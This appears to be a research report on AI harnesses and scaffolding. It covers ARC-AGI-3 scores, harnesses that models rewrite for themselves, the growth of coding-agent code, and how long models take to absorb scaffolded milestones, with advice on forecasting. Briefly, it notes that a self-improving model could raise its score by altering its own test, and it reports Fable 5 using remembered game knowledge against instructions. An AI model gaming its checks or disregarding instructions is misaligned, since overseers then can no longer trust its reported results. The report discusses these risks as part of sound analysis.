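The company that runs a model can take over a part that outside developers used to build. The clearest measurements come from the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports that the model's best scores on private games were 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

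With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter adds two kinds of memory from OpenAI's service. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and when a conversation grows long, it uses compaction, which replaces earlier text with a shorter version. ARC Prize cannot read the preserved reasoning.

OpenAI had described the effect of these features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and brief notes. A player without its earlier reasoning might work out that a switch opens a door, press it, and then have to work out again why the door was open. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history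 exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

The table gives Astra's scores and total costs at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
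| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

The adapter was cheaper at every level, so extra computation cannot explain its advantage, though it might explain the advantage of the specialised agent that Rodionov tested on the same benchmark. Reasoning effort made little difference once the model could keep its earlier work. With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort, possibly because a model with reasoning turned off works through the problem in its visible notes, which this harness keeps.

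OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarised, so the Standard harness removes something that Astra learned to rely on. The results therefore do not mean that Astra lacks the ability to play these games and gets it from the adapter. In *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, McAteer (2026), an engineer who builds agents, quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows through compaction". The skill of working from compacted history is thus partly in the weights, but the service still has to store the reasoning and pass it back.

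François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, distinguished this kind of help from a harness made for the benchmark. In a statement reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that general settings are acceptable if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and all users of the service can turn them on. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark. He accepted that different companies' settings may make comparisons less equal, as long as testers report the settings and costs clearly.

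With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the harness suited and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. That harness contained a strategy for particular games. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, supplies memory, which is useful in any long task, and Astra worked out the strategies itself. It recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans in its notes, using a compact shorthand it had invented.

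Since September, ARC Prize has reported results from both harnesses, which its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines. Neither includes a shell. Rodionov's general agent had one, and in it GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89.6% on the public games at maximum effort, compared with 38.3% in OpenAI's test. The two set-ups differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that this older model needed more than memory.

### Harnesses that models write

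ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. For a maze-like game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find routes, then programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. People used to write such tools in advance for each kind of task.

Other systems have a model design the harness before the real work begins. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, kept the model that performs the task fixed and had a second one improve the code around it. This second model, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, is called the proposer. The process has five steps:

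1. People supply a set of tasks, a way of scoring them, some existing harnesses and a short file of instructions. The system runs each harness and saves its code, its scores and a full record of every run in a folder.
2. The proposer searches the folder with ordinary commands. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per round.
3. It looks for the causes of earlier failures and writes one or more new harnesses, each a single Python file.
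4. The system checks that a new harness runs, tries it on the practice tasks and adds the results to the folder.
5. After about 20 rounds and 60 harnesses, the best candidates run on the final test.

The table compares the results with the best human-designed alternative in each experiment.

| Task | Human-designed | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts, three datasets | 40.9% | 48.6% |
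| Classifying texts, nine datasets not used in the search | 70.2% | 73.1% |
| Olympiad-level mathematics, average of five models | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5% | 37.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 76.4% |

Most of the gain on the first three datasets came from one in which the model predicts criminal charges from case descriptions. There the new harness scored 45%, against 29% for the best alternative. It also used less than a quarter as much context as the leading human design, so the gain did not come from giving the model more to read. In mathematics, the harness chose solved problems for the model to consult. This improved results by 4.7 points over giving no examples, but a standard retrieval method also improved them by 4.0 points.

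The evidence from Terminal-Bench is weaker because Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for harnesses and to produce the final scores. They looked for task-specific text in the code and argued that the benchmark was too small to divide. With Opus 4.6, Meta-Harness beat the stronger of its two human-written starting points by 1.7 points, or about one or two tasks. The hand-built agent ForgeCode scored higher, though Lee and colleagues could not reproduce its result from the published code.

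Meta-Harness also simplifies the search for a harness by letting the proposer model decide which candidate to change next, a choice earlier systems made with fixed rules. With the same proposer model and number of trials, its best harness reached 56.7% on the practice texts, compared with 45.6% for the best system with fixed rules. But the proposer needed detailed records of each run to choose well. When it was given only code and scores, its best result fell to 41.3%.

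Live-SWE-agent (Xia et al., 2025) writes its own tools while it repairs software. It starts from *mini-swe-agent*, and its prompt encourages the model to create a script whenever one would help with the current bug. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it solved about 75% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with about 71% for *mini-swe-agent*. GPT-5-Nano, a much weaker model, solved fewer bugs when it wrote its own tools than with the plain shell. A model has to judge which tool it will need and write it correctly, and a mistake in either can waste more effort than the tool saves.

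Weak models can still benefit when another system improves their harness. In *HarnessX*, the Darwin Agent Team (2026) had a separate agent edit the harness after studying records of its runs. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the edits raised scores by 44.0 points for the small model Qwen3.5-9B and by 11.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Part of the difference may be a ceiling effect, since gains were largest where the models had started lowest. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) accordingly recommend having a capable coding model repair its own harness and having an outside model repair a small model's harness.

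A model's abilities also limit how much rewriting its harness can help. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) had DeepSeek V4 Flash play text-based games and rewrite its harness. The rewriting raised scores by 15 to 39 points in four sets of moderately difficult games but did not raise them in NetHack, which is far harder. Zhou let the model reason while rewriting but not while playing, to keep its ability during play constant. The new code may therefore have stored conclusions that the model could have reached during the game if it had been allowed to reason. The result is better evidence that a model can improve a harness than that a model allowed to reason during play needs one.

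Shah and Kathrotia suggest a way to tell these limits from faults in the harness. If the model produces the right repair but a tool rejects its format, the harness is at fault. If every tool works and every attempt still gets the subject matter wrong, the model probably lacks the knowledge, and the system should leave the harness unchanged.

Automatic rewriting can also look more useful than it is. Zhou cites *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution* (2026), which found that evolved harnesses can fit their practice tasks too closely and fail to beat simple ways of using more computation with the original agent. A fair test therefore needs new tasks and equal computation for the evolved harness and the original agent.

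A machine-written harness could also supply training data. *HarnessX* then trained a task model on runs from successive versions of its harness, which added 4.7% to the gain from editing the harness alone. The experiment measured improvement inside a harness, so it does not establish whether the trained model could work without one.

### Growing code and shrinking instructions

Whole harnesses are growing even though developers keep deleting parts of them. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding agents and compared eight of them with copies from about three months earlier. OpenAI's Codex had grown from 621,000 lines of code to about 1.12 million, and Mistral Vibe from 35,600 to 63,000, but Aider, one of the oldest agents, had received only 18 sets of changes. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite*, a 2026 study of the histories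 of three other harnesses, found subtraction and reuse as well as growth. It chose those three for their differences, so it cannot show which pattern is most common.

Most of the code in the large products has little to do with solving the task. Codex's additions include a voice feature, a plugin marketplace and a system for remembering earlier sessions. About three-fifths of the code in OpenCode, another agent, consists of interfaces for people and other programs. *mini-swe-agent* remains tiny, and its reported scores are similar to those of far larger systems. These scores come from different models and test conditions, but they are consistent with a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, which found that 35 releases of a growing harness brought no significant improvement.

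Instructions to the model have shrunk in several products. McAteer reports that Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the company recently deleted 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model. Barbaste and colleagues cannot confirm this because they could examine only a March 2026 copy of Claude Code. They found that Mistral Vibe had removed the rule "Never Commit", which told the model not to save changes to a project's permanent history. Codex's newest prompts had dropped a similar rule, and software settings now control the behaviour.

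This is relocation at least as much as absorption. A developer can use a prompt to ask the model for a behavior, but a setting lets the software enforce it. If a better model no longer needed the reminder, the developer could delete the sentence without replacing it, but a developer who still wanted a guarantee would replace it with something stricter.

Some parts that guide the model's work have also stayed or spread. OpenHands rebuilt most of its software but kept a detector for five ways an agent can get stuck, such as repeating the same failed command. All four agents made by model developers now have a planning mode in which the model can read files but not change them, up from two in April. Hermes can stop the model from finishing before it has verified its work. Barbaste and colleagues did not measure how much these parts help, so developers may be keeping some that their models no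 longer need.

A layer above the harness has also appeared. In June 2026, Databricks released Omnigent, which coordinates coding agents from different companies. It leaves understanding and editing a project to those agents, and adds shared budgets, access rules and a protected environment for running code. Its makers expected these controls to be worth building even when the agents underneath are interchangeable.

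### Strategy, access, checking and permissions

The parts in these cases do four kinds of work. Strategy parts determine how the system does a task, access parts supply information or carry out actions, checking parts test results, and permissions limit what the system may do.

| Kind of part | Removed or reduced | Still in use |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Human Go games, Stockfish's formula, step-by-step prompts, sprints | Stockfish's search, KataGo's Go inputs, detectors for stuck agents |
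| Access | Special tools for viewing and editing files | Shells, files, stored reasoning, human Diplomacy games |
| Checking | Review of work that a newer model does reliably | Program tests, Lean, separate evaluators for hard work |
| Permissions | Prohibitions written in prompts | Approval rules, protected environments, company-wide settings |

Strategy parts disappear most often, because a network can learn what to try next if training shows which choices led to good results. A developer may still keep a few lines of code that work out a ladder in Go or count repeated commands, even if a large network could learn the job, because the code is more reliable and uses less computation.

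Access parts become more general instead of disappearing. A plain shell replaced many of SWE-agent's special tools, and all eleven coding agents let the model find code with general search tools, without an index based on similarity of meaning. Human games of Diplomacy are also an access part, although they look like advice on strategy, because they were the agent's only source of information about how people play, just as a shell is a coding agent's only way to see the files.

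Checks can help a model correct its work or help a person decide whether to trust that work. A model can learn to find its own mistakes, and Rajasekaran's evaluator became unnecessary for tasks that Opus 4.6 did reliably. A person who does not want to rely on the model's claims needs a check that the model does not control, such as Lean's check of a proof. This need is greater when models rewrite their own harnesses, because a model could raise its score by changing the test. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keeping graders and logs in storage that the model cannot alter.

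Permissions depend even more on staying outside the model. McAteer expects models to absorb the parts that deal with computers, but he makes an exception for permissions: "A model that absorbs permissions into itself has dissolved permissions." A model may learn to ask before it deletes a file, which can make many interruptions unnecessary, but the file's owner still needs a limit that holds when the model doesn't ask. Codex now has a model review some approval requests, which moves part of the judgement from people to a model, but it also keeps written rules and uses the operating system to restrict what a command can reach.

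## How long absorption has taken

Hand-built strategy components disappear more often than other kinds, but they have taken anywhere from two months to twenty years to do so. The absorption lag is the time between a milestone reached with scaffolding and a comparable result reached without it. Measuring the lag requires choosing the two dates and judging whether the results are comparable, and these choices can change the answer by years.

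In the table, a result counts as native even if it kept a general method such as tree search. Lags are measured from the month each result became public, except for ARC-AGI-2, where the lag starts from the month of submission.

| Scaffolded milestone | Comparable native result | Lag | What still differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov, May 1997 | AlphaZero, December 2017 | 20 years 7 months | AlphaZero kept tree search and the rules, and was far stronger |
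| Quiz questions: Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, February 2011 | GPT-3 on TriviaQA, May 2020 | 9 years 3 months | Different questions, no buzzer, no opponents |
| Go: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 19 months | Tree search, rules and board symmetries remained |
| Step-by-step reasoning: prompts with worked examples, January 2022 | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | 32 months | o1 writes much more text per answer |
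| Mathematical olympiad: AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, July 2025 | 12 months | New problems, curated solutions, parallel reasoning |
| Pokémon: Gemini 2.5 Pro finishes *Blue*, May 2025 | Claude Fable 5 finishes *FireRed*, June 2026 | 13 months | Different version of the game, unpublished harness |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles: Johan Land's system, 72.9%, December 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77.1%, February 2026 | 2 months | Land combined models from three companies |
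| FrontierMath Tier 4: Google's AI co-mathematician, 48%, May 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 97.6%, September 2026 | 4 months | Corrected problem set, different developer |

Each lag ends when someone publishes a native result, which can be long after one became possible. For example, ordinary language models were already writing out their steps on many problems before o1 appeared.

### Chess and quiz questions

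Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, examined about 200 million positions per second on purpose-built chips. It scored them with a formula of some 8,000 features that engineers and grandmasters had helped choose and tune, and it used a hand-prepared book of openings. AlphaZero taught itself to play without any of these. It never played Deep Blue, but it beat Stockfish, a much stronger program than Deep Blue. A self-taught program at Deep Blue's level might therefore have been possible sooner with enough computation.

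The lag is longer if the model must also play without search. The earliest candidate is then the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues described in 2024, almost 27 years after Deep Blue's victory, and even that relied on Stockfish to some extent.

IBM built Watson for the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. One clue in the 2011 match asked which author's most famous novel was inspired by a book about Wallachia and Moldavia. To reach the answer, Bram Stoker, Watson had to identify that the clue asked for an author, search its stored documents for candidates, score each one on many kinds of evidence, and combine the scores into a confidence estimate. Because contestants lose money for wrong answers, Watson pressed the buzzer on ordinary clues only if its confidence was high enough.

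Language models took over most of this pipeline. OpenAI reported in May 2020 that GPT-3, given 64 example questions in its prompt, correctly answered 71.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia, without looking anything up. A leading system that retrieved documents scored 68.0%. The nine-year lag is a rough estimate because nobody repeated Watson's match with a language model, Watson was never tested on TriviaQA, and GPT-3's test did not require it to decide when not to answer. Developers have since given language models web search, so looking things up has partly returned as a general tool.

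### Pokémon with fewer aids

In the Pokémon games, a player explores a region, trains creatures and defeats a series of opponents, which takes a person about 25 hours. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built the harness Gemini 2.5 Pro used to finish *Pokémon Blue*. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, the harness read part of the game's state from memory and overlaid some of it on the screenshot. Gemini could also call on two more copies of itself, one instructed to find routes and the other to solve boulder puzzles similar to Sokoban. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the project's own description, mentions a map that filled in as Gemini explored. Zhang considered adding a walkthrough but left it out to keep the run fair.

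These aids mattered because models of the time read the game's screen poorly. Julian Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon* notes that Gemini had more detailed text labels and maps than Claude had in a similar project, which makes their progress hard to compare. But the model also made a large difference, since results varied widely when other Gemini models played in the same harness.

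Claude later finished *Pokémon Red* after more than a year of attempts. *On getting unstuck* attributes this to gradual improvements in memory and spatial reasoning, and partly to new tools, such as one for saving screenshots. The developers had also removed a second model that criticised Claude's notes. This run is an intermediate case because the harness gained some parts while losing others.

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished *FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, using only raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or information from the game's memory. It didn't publish the number of attempts or the harness, so outsiders can't tell how minimal the set-up was. Another model may have finished a Pokémon game this way earlier, which would make the lag shorter than 13 months.

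*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, a post by the independent blogger qingze, tested the first part of the claim. Qingze wrote a harness of about 800 lines that showed Fable 5 only the current screenshot and the model's own notes. Fable 5 could press buttons and edit the notes, and the harness periodically had it summarise its history. Fable 5 won the first of the game's eight badges after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. This was a single run that stopped soon afterwards, so it supports the claim about screenshots but does not confirm that the model could finish the game.

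The logs also show that Fable 5 had learned about the game in training. It wrote "Oak's Parcel" in its notes 141 turns before it first received that item, despite instructions not to rely on remembered knowledge. In *Pokémon Crystal*, which is set mainly in another region, the same model and harness failed to cross an early route in 763 turns, despite several restarts. qingze suggests that Fable 5 remembered *FireRed* in more detail.

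Published game guides may therefore have supplied some of the information in the missing map, in which case that information was relocated into the training data. Gemini had probably seen similar guides, however, so they do not explain why Fable 5 could do without the labels that Gemini needed. The more likely explanation is that Fable 5 was better at reading the screen. The two *Crystal* and *FireRed* runs are too few to show how much knowledge of the guides and screen reading each contributed.

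### ARC-AGI-2 and parallel reasoning

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two attempts. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a harness that collected up to 29 answers per puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models received the grids as text in some calls and as slightly distorted images in others, and in some calls they had to write a program that performed the transformation.

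The harness then gave all the answers and their reasoning to three separate GPT-5.2 judges, each of which picked two answers. It submitted the two grids with the most support. A majority vote often fails on the hardest puzzles because most of the answers share the same mistake. In Land's own run on the public puzzles, using judges solved seven more test grids than a majority vote would have.

Land submitted the system on 15 December 2025, and ARC Prize announced its score on 3 February 2026. The upgraded Deep Think came out nine days after the announcement, and Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports that it scored 84.6%. The lag is 59 days if counted from the submission, which is the better starting point because the weeks spent on verification have no bearing on how fast models improved.

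It is also doubtful whether Deep Think counts as a native result. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) attributes the earlier version's score to parallel reasoning, which does much the same job as Land's collection of many answers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* describes the upgraded version as a mode built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Part of the work could therefore have moved from Land's code into Google's service instead of into the weights.

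Gemini 3.1 Pro is a cleaner comparison. SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 3.1 Pro model for advanced reasoning tasks* (2026) dates the model's release to 19 February, 66 days after Land's submission. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports a verified score of 77.1% for the model, more than double Gemini 3 Pro's. On a separate set of tests, the new model used about as many tokens as its predecessor but scored much higher, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. This suggests the improvement came mostly from the model rather than longer reasoning.

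Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.96 per puzzle, compared with $38.99 for Land's system. Land suspects that failed requests to OpenAI's service inflated his figure. In his public run, 84% of the requests to GPT-5.2 failed, and the system cost $19.69 per puzzle, still about twenty times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An earlier harness had already lost most of its advantage by the time ARC Prize announced Land's result. Poetiq's system had raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31.1% to 54.0%, at $30.57 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% without such a harness, at $1.90 per puzzle. Nobody has reported running Gemini 3.1 Pro inside Land's harness, so it is unknown whether the harness would still help. Land expects the same design to score higher with stronger models, but by a shrinking margin.

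### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind harness in which one agent coordinates several lines of work and others search the literature, write code, attempt proofs and review the results. The harness solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), while its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19%.

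Epoch AI entered the problems itself, and the developers did not see them. But the system could spend up to 48 hours on each problem with no limit on model calls, while Epoch's standard harness, which supplies Python, caps the number of tokens. Some of the 29-point gain could therefore come from extra computation.

QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. That score is for a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch had released the set in June, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of the 48 earlier problems had wrong reference answers, only about 28 had correct ones, and the co-mathematician's 23 would be 82% of those. This assumption is extreme, since not every error changes an answer, but it shows that the real gap between the systems may be much smaller than 50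 points.

The four-month lag is also measured between a Google harness and an OpenAI model. Another model could have passed 48% between May and September, which would make the lag shorter. But outsiders cannot see how much of Astra's work OpenAI's service organised, so it is uncertain how much of the result came from the model itself.

### Lines that had no famous successor

The eight lines in the table are a biased sample, because lines where absorption happened are easier to find than lines where nothing followed. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, for example, are familiar cases of absorption partly because well-known programs followed them. Three other game-playing programs show what such a list can miss.

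| Milestone | Human design it relied on | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Libratus beats four poker professionals, January 2017 | Simplified versions of the game, with similar situations grouped together | ReBeL, July 2020, with much less poker knowledge |
| OpenAI Five beats the world champions at *Dota 2*, April 2019 | Hand-designed rewards, scripted item purchases, game data instead of images | A retrained version with the same kinds of help |
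| AlphaStar reaches Grandmaster level at *StarCraft II*, October 2019 | Human games, structured lists of units | Research on learning from recorded human games |

Libratus had a successor in Facebook's ReBeL, which combined self-play with search, as AlphaZero did, and beat one of the professionals who had lost to Libratus. People still gave ReBeL a short list of bet sizes. But AlphaZero counts as native in the first table despite its search and encoded rules, so ReBeL should too, which makes the lag 42 months.

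Absorption was incomplete in OpenAI Five. OpenAI had repeatedly changed the program during ten months of training, so it later trained a new version from random weights in two months. The new version beat the old one in about 98% of games. Retraining removed the need to carry old weights through each redesign, but the program still relied on hand-designed rewards and prepared game data when OpenAI stopped developing it.

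Absorption also appears to be unfinished in AlphaStar's line. DeepMind found in tests that human games were essential to AlphaStar's strength, and its researchers later studied how to learn from such games more effectively. No published system appears to have matched AlphaStar through self-play alone. This does not prove current methods would fail, because the large laboratories moved on to other problems and may not have tried.

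### A survival estimate by hand

By October 2026, AlphaStar's line had gone 84 months without a native successor and OpenAI Five's had gone 90. Their full lags are unknown but must be longer than that. Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They usually use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each patient for as long as they were observed.

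The calculation starts with all eleven lines and tracks the share that have not reached a native result. Each time a line reaches one, the calculation multiplies that share by the fraction of the remaining lines that did not. If observation of a line ends before it reaches a native result, that line leaves the calculation without lowering the share.

| Months since the milestone | Lines under observation | Event | Share still waiting |
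|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91% |
| 4 | 10 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 82% |
| 12 | 9 | Olympiad | 73% |
| 13 | 8 | Pokémon | 64% |
| 19 | 7 | Go | 55% |
| 32 | 6 | Step-by-step reasoning | 45% |
| 42 | 5 | Poker | 36% |
| 84 and 90 | 4, then 3 | Observation of *StarCraft II* and *Dota 2* stops | 36% |
| 111 | 2 | Quiz questions | 18% |
| 247 | 1 | Chess | 0% |

At 32 months, for example, five of the six remaining lines had not finished, so the share fell from 55% to 55% × 5/6, or about 45%. The median lag is 32 months because this is the first value below one half. With only the nine finished lines, the median would be 19 months, so including the two unfinished ones raises it by 13 months.

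If ReBeL does not count as native, the median of the finished lines falls to 16 months, but the estimate with all eleven lines stays at 32 months. The start date chosen for ARC-AGI-2 does not affect either median, because its lag is the shortest on the list whether it is nine days or two months.

Missing lines affect the median more. If a wider search found three more unfinished lines, each about as old as AlphaStar's, the median would rise to 42 months. With five more, it would rise to 111 months, because fewer than half of the lines would have finished by the time observation of the unfinished ones stopped. An exhaustive list of scaffolded milestones might contain far more than five such lines.

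Even if the eleven lines were a random sample, a rough 93% confidence interval for the median would run from 12 months to at least seven and a half years. The method also assumes that lines that drop out would have had the same prospects as those still under observation, which is doubtful for *Dota 2* and *StarCraft II*, where the original developers stopped looking for a native result.

### Whether lags are getting shorter

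The five milestones since 2022 have lags of 2 to 32 months, while two of the earlier ones have lags of more than nine years. Some or all of this apparent shortening may be because recent milestones have not had time to show long lags. As of October 2026, a milestone from May 2026 can have a lag of at most five months.

The average lag could appear to shrink even if absorption were not speeding up. Suppose that half of all scaffolded milestones have always taken six months to absorb and the other half ten years. A list compiled today of milestones already absorbed would show an average lag of just over five years for those from 2010 but only six months for those from 2025, because the slower half of the 2025 milestones would not be on it yet.

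It is fairer to compare how many milestones had a native successor within a fixed time, leaving out those that are not yet that old. Eight of the eleven milestones are at least 24 months old. Of the six from before 2020, only Go had a native successor within 24 months. Of the two later ones, the olympiad did and step-by-step reasoning did not. If the two milestones with successors within 24 months were distributed at random among the eight, at least one would be in the later pair 46% of the time, so this is no evidence of a trend.

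The result depends on the time limit chosen. With a limit of 17 months, Pokémon counts as finishing in time, but Go, with a lag of 19 months, does not. Two of the three newer lines then finished in time, and none of the six older ones did. If the two quick lines were placed at random among the nine, both would fall in the newer group about 8% of the time. This is weak evidence that absorption times have shortened, and it overstates the case, since Pokémon is on the list partly because it had a successor.

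Some recent lags may be short because the harnesses for Pokémon, ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath all ran on general language models, and the harness developers could not change how quickly better models appeared. A competing company's next release can reach a comparable result without anyone designing a new system for the task. After Deep Blue, by contrast, researchers first had to develop a learning method that could replace its chess knowledge. Companies also test new models on popular benchmarks as soon as they release them, so a native result becomes public quickly.

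This explanation applies to harnesses around language models on tests that companies watch closely, but not to *Dota 2* or to work that nobody scores regularly. To find out whether lags are shortening more generally, researchers would need to list scaffolded milestones as they happen, before anyone knows which will have successors, and follow each group for the same length of time.

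## Discounting scaffolded milestones in forecasts

Forecasters usually have to react to a scaffolded milestone long before they know whether a native result will follow. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems earned a silver-medal score at the mathematical olympiad after experts translated the problems for them. Forecasters could not have known then that a language model would manage without translators a year later. How much they should have discounted the 2024 score depends on what they were trying to predict.

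### Three questions about one result

If a forecaster wants to know what a model can do alone now, a score from a large harness is poor evidence, and a run with a minimal harness is much better. On FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician solved 48% of the problems and its base model solved 19%, so 19% is the better estimate for this purpose. If nobody has published a minimal-harness run, the large-harness score does not set an upper limit on what the model can do alone, because some harnesses make strong models perform worse.

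Another forecaster may want to know when a model will do the task without the harness components built for it. The scaffolded milestone is useful evidence for that forecast, but how useful depends on how likely later models are to absorb those components and how long that takes.

A third may want to know what the whole system can already do in practice. No discount for the harness is needed here, because a correct proof is equally useful whoever designed the parts that found it. The relevant limits are the cost and human labour that each new task requires. In 2024, AlphaProof could help someone who had an expert translator and could wait three days, but not thousands of students who each wanted an answer within the hour.

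For dangerous abilities, the adjustment may go in the opposite direction. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) studied techniques that improve a model after its main training and are often cheap enough for many people to develop. They suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers start protective measures at capability levels below those they currently consider hazardous. Otherwise, someone could push a model past the danger level with a harness that did not exist during testing.

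### The case for a heavy discount

One reason to discount scaffolded milestones heavily is that designers who know the test can build a part for each kind of problem in it. In the comments on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), a former jury member of a similar but harder contest gave an example from the 2015 olympiad. Five of the six problems were of kinds that a dedicated system might handle, such as geometry that reduces to algebra. Such a system could score 35 points without being close to solving the sixth, a combinatorics problem.

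Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the 2024 silver. It calls AlphaGeometry 2 too specialised in a narrow field to reveal much about AI in general. AlphaProof's most impressive success was Problem 6, which almost no students solved. The problem asks for a proof that any function with one given property also has another. A person would first prove some general facts about these functions, for example that they never take the same value twice. AlphaProof instead applied the given property repeatedly until it had covered every case. Lean confirmed the proof, but Epoch AI expects this method to fail on most interesting mathematics. If so, AlphaProof's points on this problem are evidence of a less useful ability than a student's would be.

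This argument is strong about what AlphaProof could do but weaker about when another model would match its score, because that model can use a completely different method, as Gemini did.

### The case for a small discount

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that harnesses mostly bring out abilities a model already has. He calls this "unhobbling" in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compares a model without step-by-step prompting to a person who must answer a hard math problem with the first thing that comes to mind. The person would fail at problems they could easily solve on paper.

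Aschenbrenner cites large gains from harnesses. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the bugs in SWE-bench, but 14% to 23% with the harness of Devin, a coding agent. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, the older GPT-3.5 in a simple harness beat GPT-4 without one. He expected developers to train models to plan, notice errors and keep working for long periods, so that the models could do what the harness had done. On this view, a scaffolded milestone roughly shows what the next models will do without the scaffold.

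Davidson and colleagues put such improvements on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computation C and given an enhancement scores as well as an unenhanced model trained with C′, the gain is C′/C. They could usually estimate only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20. Most of the enhancements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and the extra training typically used less than 1% as much computation as the original training.

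Neither source isolates the effect of harnesses. Toolformer's weights changed when it learned to use the tools, and "unhobbling" includes further training and longer context windows. Aschenbrenner also reports that GPT-4's success on a set of agent tasks rose from 5% to nearly 40%, but this increase reflects better training as well as better tools and scaffolding. One of the survey's clearer harness results is a gain of more than 10 on HumanEval for an agent that searches over possible programs, but that agent used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

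Davidson and colleagues also warn that an enhancement often helps in only one domain, whereas more training computation tends to help in many. A harness that matches the gain from five times the training computation on one test is therefore much less valuable than a model trained with that much computation. Forecasts of general progress should discount the harness's gain even if the next model absorbs the harness completely.

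Much of the disagreement is about whether a part brings out knowledge the model already has or supplies knowledge it lacks. The sentence "Let's think step by step" contains nothing about the problem, so any improvement must come from the model. A translator's Lean statement contains an expert's understanding of the problem, and a map of a Pokémon level contains facts that the model failed to see. A small discount is reasonable for a milestone that depended on a part that brings out knowledge. If the part supplied knowledge, a small discount requires separate evidence that models are learning to supply the missing information themselves.

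### Milestones as dated signals

A forecaster can also treat the milestone as an early event in a longer sequence and ask whether it came sooner or later than expected. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a year-by-year story about AI, describes such a sequence. In it, programmers connect several prompted copies of a model into "bureaucracies", which this report calls harnesses. These are not very useful in 2022 and still unreliable in 2024. In 2025, developers put a large model inside a bigger system and train the whole system by reinforcement learning, and it plays Diplomacy as well as human experts. A year later, the same technique produces assistants that do useful work.

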